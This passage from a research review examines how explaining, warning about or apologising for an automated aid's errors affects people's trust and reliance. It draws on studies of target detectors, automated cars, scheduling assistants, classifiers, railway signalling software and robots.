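In Dzindolet and colleagues' causal account, a student starts out expecting the detector to do well. Then she sees a soldier in plain view on a slide and finds that the detector has missed him. She cannot think why a program that looks for people would miss such an obvious one, so she takes the error as a sign that the detector is unreliable. Her trust falls, and when she has to choose between the detector's answers and her own, she chooses her own. If she already knows why the detector might err, she does not conclude from the error that the whole program is unreliable, so she keeps trusting it.

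Study 1 supports the beginning of this account. Study 2 fits the claim that seeing individual errors lowers trust, as does Madhavan and colleagues' later finding that misses on easy targets are especially harmful. But there is no direct evidence for the middle step, in which the student looks for a cause and fails to find one, because the experimenters did not measure what students thought had caused the errors. The students explained their ratings and justified their decisions, but a student could write that she trusted the detector less because it missed a soldier without saying why she thought it missed him.

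The explanation also addresses a different error from the one in this account. The student loses trust because the detector misses a soldier standing in the open, whereas shading that looks human explains false alarms, in which the detector reports a soldier who is not there.

False alarms are also harder for a student to recognise than misses where the soldier is in plain view. If she sees only trees and the detector displays "present", she may have overlooked a well-hidden soldier. So the explanation covered the errors students were least able to notice, and it still raised trust.

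Students may have drawn a more general lesson from the explanation, such as that the detector responds to shapes and contrasts without understanding what a soldier is. Someone who knows this might accept some silly mistakes, both misses and false alarms. Or the content of the explanation may have mattered very little, as the excuse and endorsement readings suggest. The group's account predicts that a reason should preserve trust only after errors it could plausibly explain. To test this, researchers could give some students a reason for misses and others a reason for false alarms, then expose both groups to both kinds of error.

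### What the students could have done with the reason

A student who learns that shading confuses the detector could ignore its reports of soldiers among trees and follow it elsewhere. In their 2001 framework, Dzindolet and colleagues discuss a model by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman that treats trust as the perceived probability that a system will be right in a given situation. In that model, learning about the shading should lower the student's trust on wooded slides and perhaps raise it on open ground.

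Study 3 could not have shown such a change because each student chose only once, at the end, whether to take all of the detector's answers or none.

Students also probably had nothing to learn from the explanation. The detector was simulated, and the experimenters decided how many errors it made. Unless they also placed its false alarms on slides with suggestive shadows, the explanation was not true of the errors students saw, and a student who used it would have distrusted the wrong slides. Its failure to help students tell good aids from bad is therefore only weak evidence about accurate explanations of real failures.

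A more direct way to test an explanation of errors is to ask people to predict the errors. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes a system Bansal and colleagues built in 2014 that lists, in plain language, the conditions under which a computer-vision program is likely to fail. They judged these descriptions by how accurately people could use them to predict failures. Dzindolet's group did not evaluate the quality of their explanation, so a student could have trusted the detector more without understanding it better.

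### How far to rely on the result

The studies averaged 73 students each, split between several conditions, so the groups in Study 3 were probably small. With 18 students in each of two groups, for example, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their rates of reliance can be as wide as 33 percentage points. A study of that size can detect a large effect of explaining errors, but it cannot rule out that students relied somewhat more on the better of the two detectors. The finding that reliance rose even when it should not have is therefore more secure than the finding that it rose to the same level for both detectors.

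The participants were also students with little to gain or lose. The effect of higher stakes is unclear, and the 2001 framework contains conflicting predictions. In it, Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people work harder when the outcome matters and so leave less to automation. They suggest that disuse may be the bigger problem in combat, and mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. But they also predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in their earlier experiments with cafeteria coupons. A soldier might need much more than a sentence about shading before relying on a detector that had just missed someone.

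Study 3 also tested only one kind of explanation. The experimenters gave a single cause for the program's errors, a feature of the scene that might also confuse a person. Many people have mistaken a shadow for a figure, so this kind of error is easy to forgive. Students might have responded differently to an equally good explanation that made the program look badly built, such as a programmer's error or a rule that ignores colour, because they would have had less reason to forgive the mistake.

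Even the increase in trust is hard to interpret precisely. Dzindolet and colleagues called for valid and reliable questionnaires on trust in automation, which suggests they were not satisfied with the existing ones. They also wanted more research on how people differ in their reliance on automation.

### Has anyone repeated it?

No direct replication of Study 3 appears to exist. A replication would need the same task, a detector better or worse than the participants, and an explanation given to only some of them. This is a serious gap because the groups were so small and the second half of the result is so awkward.

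The experiment in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* used a similar task but told some participants how often an automated target-recognition system raised false alarms. These participants trusted the system more than those who did not know the rate, and their trust was no lower when the rate was high than when it was low.

This looks like the 2003 result, but equal trust was more defensible here because the researchers kept the system's overall reliability the same in both conditions. The system with more false alarms also had fewer misses, so participants who trusted both systems equally were not making the mistake Dzindolet's students made with the worse detector.

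The experiment suggests that people may not need to know why an aid errs to trust it more, since these participants learned only how often one kind of error occurred. If an error rate alone can raise trust, the reason given in Study 3 may have worked partly because students learned something about the errors, rather than because they learned the cause.

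## Does the cause people assign to an error change how much they trust the system?

Dzindolet and colleagues thought students lost trust in the detector because they could not see why it erred, but never asked the students why they thought it erred. When other researchers have asked people what caused a machine's failure, people have often blamed the machine. Whether they are wrong to do so depends on how much the cause of an error should matter.

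### How much should one error count?

Take an invented example. A user has an aid that is either good, with errors in 10% of cases, or poor, with errors in 40%. She thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that it is good. Then it makes an error. A poor aid is four times as likely to err as a good one, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, cuts her odds to a quarter:

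$$\text{odds after the error} = \frac{4}{1}\times\frac{0.10}{0.40} = \frac{1}{1}$$

Her confidence that the aid is good should fall from 80% to 50%, and the accuracy she expects from it should fall from 84% to 75%. If she is right 80% of the time on her own, she should rely on the aid before the error but not after it.

Now suppose she learns that thick fog caused the error, and that such fog makes good and poor aids equally likely to err. The error is then no evidence about which kind she has, so her odds stay at 4 to 1 and she should keep using the aid. But she is right to discount the error only if fog was the cause. If the cause was a weakness more common in poor aids, she will keep following an aid that she should expect to do worse than she would alone.

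The cause must also be weak evidence of the aid's general quality, and even a cause outside the aid can be strong enough evidence to fail this test. Glare comes from the sun, but a good camera copes with it better than a bad one, so an error caused by glare is still some evidence of a poor aid. Even fog may matter to her decision. If her workplace is often foggy, she should expect more errors from any aid and rely on it less, unless fog hampers her just as much.

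Excusing some errors should make the rest stronger evidence that an aid is poor. Suppose fog causes errors in 5% of all cases with either aid. The good aid then errs for other reasons in 5% of cases and the poor one in 35%, so an error in clear air cuts the odds that the aid is good by a factor of seven, to 4 to 7. If the user knows that fog sometimes causes errors but cannot tell which ones, she has no grounds for discounting any particular error, and her odds should still fall to 1 to 1. The students in Dzindolet's third study were in much the same position, since they knew that shading could cause the detector to make mistakes but not which mistakes it had caused.

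A user who excuses every error can become confident that a poor aid is good. A good aid is right 90% of the time and a poor one 60%, so each correct answer multiplies the odds that the aid is good by 1.5. In 20 cases, a typical poor aid gets 12 right and 8 wrong. A user who counts all 20 answers ends with odds of about 126 to 1 that the aid is poor. If she excuses the 8 errors but still counts the 12 correct answers, she ends with odds of about 519 to 1 that it is good. Students who treated the shading as an excuse for every mistake could have gone wrong in this way.

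### Blaming the machine for a joint failure

People tend to take credit for success and blame something else for failure, which psychologists call a self-serving bias. Moon and Nass (1998), in *Are Computers Scapegoats*, tested whether this bias extends to computers. Their 80 participants had either more or less control over the outcome, and worked with a computer whose "personality" was either similar to their own or different. People whose computer had a similar personality blamed it less and themselves more after a bad outcome, and gave it more of the credit after a good one, than people whose computer had a different personality. People with more control held themselves more responsible for both good and bad outcomes.

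Control is relevant to responsibility, but a computer's personality is relevant only if it affected the result. Each of the eight groups had only ten people, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but they suggest that people judge the cause of a failure partly by how they feel about the machine.

Later work is consistent with this. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, cite several authors for the view that users tend to blame a system for errors and bad outcomes. These include Madhavan and Wiegmann, who compared trust in people with trust in machines in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007). Douer and Meyer also cite van Dongen and van Maanen (2006) for the claim that users take a system's errors as evidence of what the system is like, often ignoring temporary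 or uncontrollable outside causes, but do not judge their own errors this way.

This kind of double standard could lead people to over-reject a system even if they have no particular dislike of machines. If a student excused half of her own errors but none of the detector's, a detector that made half as many errors as she did would seem no better to her than her own judgment.

Douer and Meyer's own experiment compared how people assigned blame with how they behaved. They put 60 engineering students in pairs and asked one of each pair to inspect items from an imaginary factory while the other watched. The inspector saw a rectangle and judged from its height whether the item was defective. Heights for good and defective items overlapped, so an inspector judging by height alone could expect to be right about 69% of the time. An alert system gave a verdict alongside the rectangle. Each pair worked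 through 100 items with a system that was right 69% of the time and 100 with one that was right 87% of the time. Inspectors gained or lost points on every item and saw at once whether they had been correct.

The researchers measured the inspector's share of responsibility by how unpredictable her actions remained to someone who knew what the alert had shown:

$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{H(\text{action}\mid\text{alert})}{H(\text{action})}$$

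Here $H$ is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The share is 0% if the inspector always does what the alert indicates and 100% if the alert doesn't affect her decision. An inspector who made the best use of both systems would have a share of 69% with the weaker system and 12% with the stronger one.

Inspectors behaved as this model predicted, and they and the observers gave similar ratings of how capable the person and the system were. Yet inspectors blamed bad outcomes more on the system's characteristics than on their own limitations. Douer and Meyer had expected this bias mainly with the weaker system, which was exactly as good at the task as the inspector and so no more to blame. Observers, by contrast, gave the system too little weight when judging the inspector's contribution.

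So people can blame a machine unfairly and still use it reasonably well. Immediate feedback on every item may have helped the inspectors do this, and people who rarely learn the right answer might do worse. Douer and Meyer warn that users of a system much better than they are may interfere more than they should because they feel they contribute little.

### Will it happen again?

Researchers disagree about whether people blame machines more than they blame other people. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants each read six stories in which a driver's mistake led to a crash. They blamed machine drivers more than human ones. In *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, 628 people across three studies read about driving, medicine and military decisions. They blamed whoever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was a person or a machine. *Low-rank human-like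 agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes two earlier crash studies, one in which people blamed the automated vehicle more and one in which they blamed the human driver more.

The kind of machine may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Hinds and colleagues found that people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failure. Kim and Hinds found that people gave more blame or credit to a robot that acted autonomously, even when its autonomy had not directly contributed to the result.

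In the crash stories, participants blamed both kinds of driver more for mistakes in simple situations than in complex ones (p = .004), a result that matters more for trust. This makes sense, because even a good driver might fail in a complex situation, just as both aids fail in thick fog in the invented example. It also fits the finding that people lose more trust in a target-detection aid when it misses easy targets. But the participants were judging blame, and someone deciding whether to use a system again needs to know how likely it is to fail again.

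In *Robots or frontline employees?* (2020), Belanche, Casaló and colleagues asked 331 Americans to imagine being served well or badly by a hotel receptionist, who was either a person or a robot. After bad service, participants held the robot less responsible than the employee (3.09 against 3.95 on a five-point scale), and they held the hotel slightly more responsible when the receptionist was a robot. But they thought the failure more likely to recur with the robot (6.21 on a seven-point scale) than with the employee (5.68). After good service, they thought it equally likely to recur with either (6.38).

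People therefore put little blame on the robot but still expected it to fail again. In the invented example, the expectation of failure, rather than the blame, should affect reliance. Customers who think a robot's failures come from its programming have good reason to expect more of them, since the programming stays the same from day to day.

In a second experiment with 229 people, Belanche and colleagues tested whether describing the robot differently would change this expectation. The failure took place in a restaurant, and two added sentences described the robot waiter as either mechanical and repetitive or able to analyse and learn. Participants rated the chance of another failure at 6.25 for the mechanical robot, 5.94 for the learning robot and 5.43 for a human waiter. Describing the robot as able to learn closed a little over a third of the gap between the mechanical robot and the human.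 That description would justify more optimism only if the robot really did learn from its failures.

Belanche and colleagues asked participants how likely a similar situation was to occur again at that hotel or restaurant, without mentioning the robot or the waiter. A guest who returns to a hotel may meet a different receptionist but could expect the same robot, or another running the same program. Some of the difference may therefore reflect an expectation of meeting a different employee, rather than a belief that machines improve less than people do. The researchers also did not ask whether participants would trust or use the service again.

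### Sensor errors and road blocks

Driving research provides more direct evidence about trust. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (Kaufman, 2025) cites an experiment as showing that a vehicle's own errors damage trust more than external errors, such as those caused by other drivers or road conditions. The original experiment, reported in *Trust Dynamics in Human-AV (Automated Vehicle) Interaction* (Luo, Chu and Yang, 2020), was small and made a slightly different comparison, because the external events were traffic jams and road blocks, not mistakes by other drivers.

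Sixteen people each took four rides as passengers in a simulated automated car. At every junction, the screen showed the direction the car planned to take. The car failed to go that way 15% of the time on some rides and 40% of the time on others. The cause was equally likely to be a sensor error or an obstruction, and an on-screen message and a voice told the passenger which it was. The car then planned a new route. After each junction, passengers moved a slider to show how much they trusted the car.

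| What happened at the junction | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| The car went the way it had planned | +3.31 |
| A traffic jam or road block prevented it | −0.91 |
| A sensor error prevented it | −11.35 |

The drop in trust after an obstruction was too small to distinguish from no change. Going by these averages, it would have taken between three and four successful junctions to restore trust to its previous level after a sensor error. Passengers also lost more trust when the new route was longer (p = .046), although the added length was random.

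Luo and colleagues suggest that designers could prevent sharp losses of trust by framing errors as external, such as by blaming a sensor error on harsh weather. Their experiment only weakly supports this, because a car that turns away from a blocked road has made no error for its passengers to excuse. The passengers rightly distinguished a fault from an obstacle. To test the framing, the researchers would have had to give different passengers different explanations for the same sensor error.

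The suggestion is also risky. Bad weather excuses a sensor error only if a good car's sensors would have failed too, and passengers in rainy places still need to know that the car performs poorly in rain. The messages in this experiment came from the simulator and were always true. Luo and colleagues point out that a real car would have to diagnose its own failures and might report a traffic jam that did not exist.

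Passengers who notice that an automated car's explanation is false may trust the car less. Kaufman showed 232 people videos of a car driving correctly, with commentary that was accurate, wrong about why the car was acting, or wrong about both what it was doing and why. The driving was identical in all three versions, but wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and less confident in its driving, especially when the commentary was wrong about both. The results suggest that a false excuse for a real mistake could lose more trust than it preserves, but the study did not test this because the car made no driving errors.

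### The same tutor with two labels

People sometimes come up with causes of their own. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) gave 27 computer science students two tutoring sessions by text chat. The students had to explain in plain English what short pieces of Python code did. The researchers told them that one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same person wrote the messages in both sessions.

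In interviews afterwards, 14 students commented on real or apparent inaccuracies, how the tutor had handled their questions or how strictly it had judged their wording. They reported clear mistakes equally often whether the tutor was labelled "human" or "AI". Noticing a mistake lowered their opinion of the tutor, but they usually explained it away or played it down, especially if the tutor had admitted and corrected it. Vu and colleagues found no consistent difference in reactions between the two labels.

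Two students did refer to whether they thought the tutor was an AI or a human. One wrote that some code removed everything except strings from a list, when it actually removed the strings, and the "AI" tutor accepted the answer. The student discovered the tutor's mistake on seeing model answers, called it expected, and said that "AI doesn't remember a lot, I guess." The other student said "We humans make mistakes" about a "human" tutor that marked a correct answer wrong and quickly reversed the decision.

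The first student's explanation was false, since there was no AI to forget anything. It seems to have come from a general belief about AI. The student blamed a lasting weakness in the tutor, which should harm trust more than other kinds of cause, but was as forgiving as the student who blamed human fallibility. Perhaps this is because both students thought the weakness was common to every tutor of that kind. If all AI tutors forget things, one lapse does not show that this tutor is worse than the others, although it is still a reason to check any AI's grading.

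The two remarks are by different people about different mistakes, one of which the tutor had corrected unprompted, so they cannot show that the two causes affect trust equally. They do show that a listener may already have a cause in mind before anyone offers one. An explanation of errors then has to replace that belief, and a student who already expects an AI to forget may not need an explanation to keep using it.

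### From explanation to reliance

To show that explaining errors works by changing the cause people assign to them, researchers would need to vary the explanation, ask people what they think caused the errors, and observe whether they use the aid. Dzindolet and colleagues varied the explanation and observed use, but did not ask people what they thought caused the errors. Belanche and colleagues measured expectations of another failure, but not trust or use. Luo and colleagues told passengers the cause and measured trust, but did not observe whether they chose to use the car.

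In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, Schoenherr and Thomson (2024) ran two experiments in which university students read about automation failures. The students rated how responsible and how trustworthy those involved were, and indicated what type of explanation they preferred. They judged the failures as outsiders and did not have to decide whether to rely on the system themselves.

The evidence is better for the last step, from trust to use. *The dynamics of trust* describes two experiments in simulated process control that compared automation with human partners. In the first, people's trust was related to the tasks they handed over in the same way for both, but less strongly for human partners. If attributing an error to a different cause did raise trust in an automated aid, people would probably rely on it somewhat more.

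Measuring which causes students blame for an error would show how much of an explanation's effect on reliance could come from changing those attributions. Suppose an explanation raises the share of students who blame a temporary cause from 20% to 60%, and that blaming a temporary cause makes a student 30 percentage points more likely to choose the detector. Changed attributions would raise reliance by 12 points (0.4 × 30). If reliance rose by 40 points, most of the effect would have to come from something else, such as students taking the explanation as an endorsement.

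The 30 points in that calculation would be hard to estimate from questionnaires alone, because students who already like a detector may both excuse its errors and choose to rely on it, without the excuse affecting the choice. Moon and Nass's results make this a serious possibility, since their participants blamed a computer less when its personality resembled their own.

A better test would randomly assign the cause that students are told. All the students could watch the same detector make the same errors. Some would then be told that a smudged lens, now cleaned, had caused the errors, and others that the program has a lasting blind spot. If attributions matter, the first group should rely on the detector more. The experimenters would also have to make the lens explanation true by having the errors stop once the lens was clean. Otherwise, greater reliance would only show that people can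 be persuaded to trust a detector that is still failing.

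## Does telling people in advance why a system may fail protect trust when it does?

A warning about a system's failures could lower people's trust before anything goes wrong, perhaps so much that they never use the system. It could also protect their trust later, because a failure they expect shocks them less. The sentence about shading in the 2003 experiment may have protected trust in this way, if students heard it before they saw any errors.

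A warning can both lower initial trust and reduce how far trust falls after errors, which makes its benefit easy to overstate. Suppose one user expects an aid to be right 95% of the time, and another, who has read a warning, expects 85%. Each gives her expectation as much weight as 20 observed cases. The aid then gets 16 of 20 cases right. Each user averages her expectation with what she saw, so the first lowers her estimate to 87.5% and the second to 82.5%. The warned user's trust has fallen by 2.5 points instead of 7.5, but only because it started lower, and she still trusts the aid less than the other user does.

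For the warned user to end up trusting the aid more, disappointment must do some harm of its own. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, use a theory of this kind, the expectation confirmation model, in which people's satisfaction depends on the gap between what they expected and what they got. In the example, the aid falls short of the first user's expectation by 15 points and of the second's by 5. If each point of shortfall takes a further $k$ points off trust, the two users end at:

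$$\text{no warning: } 87.5-15k \qquad\qquad \text{warning: } 82.5-5k$$

The warned user then trusts the system more if $k$ is above 0.5. A smaller fall in trust is therefore weak evidence that a warning protects trust. Better evidence would be that warned people trust the system more after a failure than unwarned people do.

### A car that stops itself

Researchers at Ulm University tested both predictions in a driving simulator. Their 47 participants rode in a highly automated car on a motorway, played a game on a tablet, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each overtaking manoeuvre. About halfway through, the car malfunctioned for some of them and went into a "safe mode", in which it pulled over and stopped.

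Before the drive, the researchers told about half the participants that the car can malfunction when reflections and glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, make its sensor readings ambiguous. These participants also heard in detail how the safe mode works and went through a malfunction in a practice drive. The others learned only that the car would go into a safe mode if it malfunctioned. Each of the four groups had 11 to 13 people.

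| Group | Before the malfunction | Just after | One rating later | End of drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction, no reasons given | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Malfunction, reasons given | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| No malfunction, no reasons given | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |
| No malfunction, reasons given | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.98 |

The researchers found that trust fell and then recovered among uninformed drivers who had a malfunction (p = .039), but they did not find this pattern among informed drivers who had one (p = .20). The informed drivers' trust fell by 0.08 points when the car malfunctioned and by 0.12 when it did not. The researchers suggest that drivers may have been more critical at that point because they had to answer more questions than usual.

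The dip was significant in only one group, but that does not establish that the groups differed. The published means and test results imply a p-value of about .14 for the difference between the two dips. The difference favours the explanation, but chance could easily have produced it.

The evidence on whether the explanation lowered initial trust is also inconclusive. Just before the main drive, informed drivers rated their trust at 5.19 and uninformed drivers at 5.33. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .63), but its 95% margin of error is about 0.6 points, so the explanation could have lowered initial trust by more than the 0.47 points uninformed drivers lost after the malfunction.

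The uninformed drivers' trust was almost back to its earlier level by the next rating anyway, and by the end of the drive it was slightly higher than the informed drivers' trust. Preventing such a brief dip is useful mainly if people might abandon the system during it. The researchers measured trust only by questionnaire, so the study does not show whether these drivers would have done so. The malfunction was also mild, since the car stopped safely.

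### The reason or the practice?

Unlike the others, the informed drivers knew why the car might malfunction, knew what it would do, and had seen it happen. Any of these could have kept their trust steady.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests that practice alone does not prevent the dip in trust. All 31 participants experienced a malfunction during their practice drive without being told why. When the car malfunctioned again in the main drive for 16 of them, their trust still fell from 5.69 to 5.06 before recovering to 5.74 (p = .001).

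These participants had also practised taking over when the car reached the limits of what it could handle. Their trust still dipped after the first takeover request in the main drive. It fell again after a second request near the end and had not recovered by the last rating.

This makes it more likely that the information protected trust in the later experiment, although both experiments were small and differed in other ways. The cause of the malfunction may not have been the important part of that information, since drivers may care more about whether the car will stop safely than about why it is stopping. To test this, researchers would need one group that hears only about reflections and another that hears only about the safe mode.

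### Failures that keep happening

People may not recover their trust as easily if a system keeps failing in the same way. The dissertation *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* reports a simulator study of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. The system's sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in.

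The study had 51 participants in three matched groups of 17. One group read a correct description of the system. Another read an idealised description that left out its problems, and the third read an over-critical one that added problems that never occurred. All three groups drove the same 56 km of motorway with the same system, three times over six weeks.

Trust grew steadily among drivers who had read the correct description. It also grew in the over-critical group, but from a lower starting point. In the idealised group it declined steadily and did not recover. Overstating the system's faults therefore lowered trust at first, consistent with the pessimistic prediction, but drivers came to trust the system more when they found it worked better than expected.

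Trust recovered within minutes among the Ulm drivers who heard no reasons, but it never recovered in the idealised group. One likely explanation is that the Ulm drivers experienced a single malfunction followed by faultless driving, whereas the cruise control had the same limits on every trip. The idealised group had also read a misleadingly favourable description, which is worse than reading nothing about failures. Some of their lost trust may have been a reaction to that description, but measuring how much would have required a group that read no description.

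The study also measured behaviour by giving participants a visual task to do while driving. The researchers assumed that drivers who expected a problem would do less of the task. Drivers with the correct description cut back in situations the system might not handle, while those with the idealised description did so only after experiencing the problem once. The warning helped people adjust to particular situations, which is a better sign of calibrated trust than a high rating.

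Knowing a system's limits may also matter more than trust when the system fails. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that users' reactions to a system failure depended on how they understood the system, but not on how much they trusted it.

Warnings lose their effect over time, however. Drivers in the simulator study tended to forget problems they had read about but never met, and were already less alert to them on the second trip. The same thing happened on real roads, where 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove one route ten times in two months. Their trust rose quickly at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours. The road study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the manual caused the rise. Forgetting is still a problem for any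 warning about rare failures, and the dissertation recommends that cars periodically remind drivers of the system's limits.

### An assistant that was wrong half the time

Kocielnik and colleagues tested warnings on software that does much worse than people expect. Their scheduling assistant looked for meeting requests in emails and highlighted them so users could add the meetings to a calendar with a click. In early tests, people expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50%.

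Two versions of a tool that highlights meeting requests in emails each made ten mistakes in 20 emails. One missed eight requests and highlighted two sentences that were not requests, while the other missed two and wrongly highlighted eight. Users were happier with the second version, rated it about 13 percentage points more accurate and were more willing to use it, probably because ignoring a wrong highlight takes less effort than scheduling a meeting by hand.

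The researchers tried three ways of preparing people:

- a gauge showing that the assistant was right 50% of the time
- an explanation, with four example sentences, that it examines each sentence for words to do with meetings
- a slider that let users choose between more detections and fewer

In a first study with 116 usable participants, the gauge lowered people's expectations by about 12 percentage points, but people who had just read the figure of 50% still expected the assistant to do better than that. The explanation made people feel they understood the assistant better.

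In a second study, people handled the 20 emails and then rated how willing they would be to use the assistant, on a seven-point scale. With the version that mostly missed requests, people who had seen one of the three preparations rated it 5.23, and those who had seen none rated it 4.56 (p < .05). The two groups had started out about equally willing, so this difference is what we would expect if the warning was protective. With the other version, preparation made no significant difference. The researchers argue that this version roughly met people's expectations, so there was no disappointment to prevent.

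Compared with no preparation, the slider significantly reduced the loss of willingness. The gauge also seemed to reduce it, but the evidence was weaker (p < .1), and the explanation had no significant effect. The last result is a little surprising because one of the example sentences showed the assistant missing a likely request ("Can we discuss in the morning?"), apparently for lack of keywords, and this was the kind of mistake that bothered people most. But these groups had only 16 to 24 people each, and the three methods did not differ significantly from one another. The study therefore doesn't show whether explaining the cause adds anything to stating the error rate.

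It is also unclear whether people should have been more willing to use the assistant. It was wrong half the time, but each correct highlight saved a user from entering a meeting by hand. Kocielnik and colleagues did not compare using the assistant with working without one. Preparing people made them more willing to use it, but did not measurably change how accurately they handled the emails or how long they took.

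### What a general disclaimer leaves out

People can accept that any machine may fail and still be surprised when a particular one does. Many language-model products carry a notice that the model can make mistakes, but the notice doesn't give an error rate, a cause or any indication of which answers to check. Participants in several of these experiments heard something equally vague and still lost trust. Dzindolet's students knew from the start that the detector was not always accurate, and the uninformed drivers in Ulm knew that their car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

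Language models also differ from a car that pulls over in that users often do not notice the failure. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who never learned the right answers found a model that was always wrong at least as persuasive as one that was always right. Their trust did not need protecting, so a notice would help them only if it made them check more. Users may also forget a notice about mistakes they never see, as drivers forgot the limits of cruise control that they never encountered.

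A more specific notice could list what the model does badly, such as recalling exact quotations or events after its training ended. Users could then check those answers and rely on the others. Such a notice would be closer to the correct description of cruise control, which did change how drivers behaved in particular situations.

### When the errors match the warning

A specific warning may not protect trust when a system makes errors the warning does not cover. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, told 130 online participants that an image classifier could recognise cats and dogs but no other animals. Participants then had 18 seconds to check each set of 15 labelled pictures and correct any mistakes. Every set contained five mistakes. For half the participants, these were all on other small mammals,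 such as squirrels, as the warning implied. For the rest, they were all on cats and dogs, which the classifier was supposed to recognise.

Both groups also saw a yellow border, marking low confidence, around every picture the classifier had got wrong. Participants could therefore find the mistakes by colour alone, which limits the experiment as a test of the warning.

| Measure | Errors on other animals | Errors on cats and dogs | p |
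|---|---|---|---|
| How clear the classifier's process was (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 2.85 | .039 |
| How well it performed (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.14 | .127 |
| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 3.60 | 3.51 | .729 |
| Mistakes corrected per set, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.57 | .001 |
| Time to correct a mistake (seconds) | 9.1 | 9.6 | .026 |

People found the classifier's process clearer when its errors matched the warning, but they were no more inclined to rely on it. Harris and colleagues compared the groups on six measures, and the difference in corrections would remain significant after a standard adjustment for that many tests, but the difference in clarity (p = .039) would not.

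In their comments, participants who saw the classifier fail on squirrels often said that nobody had trained it to recognise them. Those who saw it fail on cats and dogs suggested their own causes, such as lighting, angle or breed. Some people in both groups thought the classifier reliable because it flagged all its mistakes, while others checked every picture anyway.

The group with the more understandable errors left about 15% of them uncorrected, compared with 9% in the other group. The reason is unclear, since errors such as confusing a squirrel with a cat are easy to spot. Harris and colleagues suggest that these participants may have become complacent and looked less carefully, which fits their faster responses, but add that the difference is small and may be spurious. The two groups also saw different pictures, so the warning may not have caused the difference.

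Low intentions to rely on this classifier were not over-rejection, because it was right on two thirds of the pictures and participants could do far better by checking. Every group in the experiment also received a warning, so the results are evidence about whether it matters which errors a warning covers, but not about whether warning people helps at all.

### People who have used a system for years

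Participants in all these experiments were new to the system. Railway signallers in Britain, by contrast, work every day with software that sets routes for trains automatically. It does not show which route it will set next, but signallers can step in and set one themselves. Researchers watched 21 signallers, each with at least five years' experience with the software, in four control centres. They watched for 90 minutes at a time, recorded what the signallers were doing every five seconds, and then gave them a questionnaire about the software.

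Signallers spent between 1% and 19% of their time intervening, although conditions at each workstation were mostly similar from one observation to the next. The signallers who intervened least at each workstation were more likely than those who intervened most to say that they trusted the software and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought the software was.

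This suggests that understanding still matters once people have had years to judge a system's performance for themselves. But the comparison was between about eight signallers and five others, and it covered 19 statements for each of three kinds of activity, making 57 tests. About three would be significant by chance. Nine were, all in the expected direction, so chance is unlikely to explain them all.

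It is less certain that understanding the software causes signallers to leave it alone. Those who understand it may leave it alone because they can predict it, or those who leave it alone may have fewer occasions to be puzzled by it. The questionnaire also recorded only how well signallers felt they understood the software, not whether they were right.

The signallers who intervened more often were not necessarily wrong to do so either. All of them agreed that the software performs well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it performs well when services are disrupted. Someone who understands the software well would step in more during disruption.

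## Does an explanation given after an error restore trust?

Users often get no useful warning before a system fails, so designers must decide how the system should respond afterwards. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines trust repair as an act by an autonomous system to raise a person's trust again after something has lowered it. The act is usually a short message, which can raise trust without giving the user a better reason to trust the system.

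Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, distinguish four kinds of message. An apology expresses regret, a denial rejects blame and often redirects it, an explanation gives the reason for the failure, and a promise states an intention to do better. The University of Michigan's *Robots who goof* describes an experiment in which robots, by design, picked up a few wrong boxes and then made one of these statements.

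| Form | What the robot said | What a user could infer about the next box, if it were true |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" | Only that the robot can recognise its mistake |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong" | The robot is no worse than it seemed before |
| Explanation | "I see that was the wrong serial number" | What kind of mistake to look for |
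| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" | The robot will make fewer mistakes |

The explanation did the most to restore people's belief in the robot's integrity, although users learned from it only that the robot had the wrong serial number, not why this happened or whether it would happen again.

Other explanations include more than a cause. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes a message that attributes a wrong delivery to a smudged camera and adds that a staff member has cleaned the lens. The cleaning is the best reason to expect that the error won't happen again. If this message restored more trust than an apology, naming the cause might have contributed little to the difference.

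### How large is the effect?

A 2025 meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert combined 22 studies of trust repair by robots, with 3,763 participants. Every study included a condition with no repair attempt. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but that the overall effect was small. Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful." Hindi does not give a separate figure for explanations.

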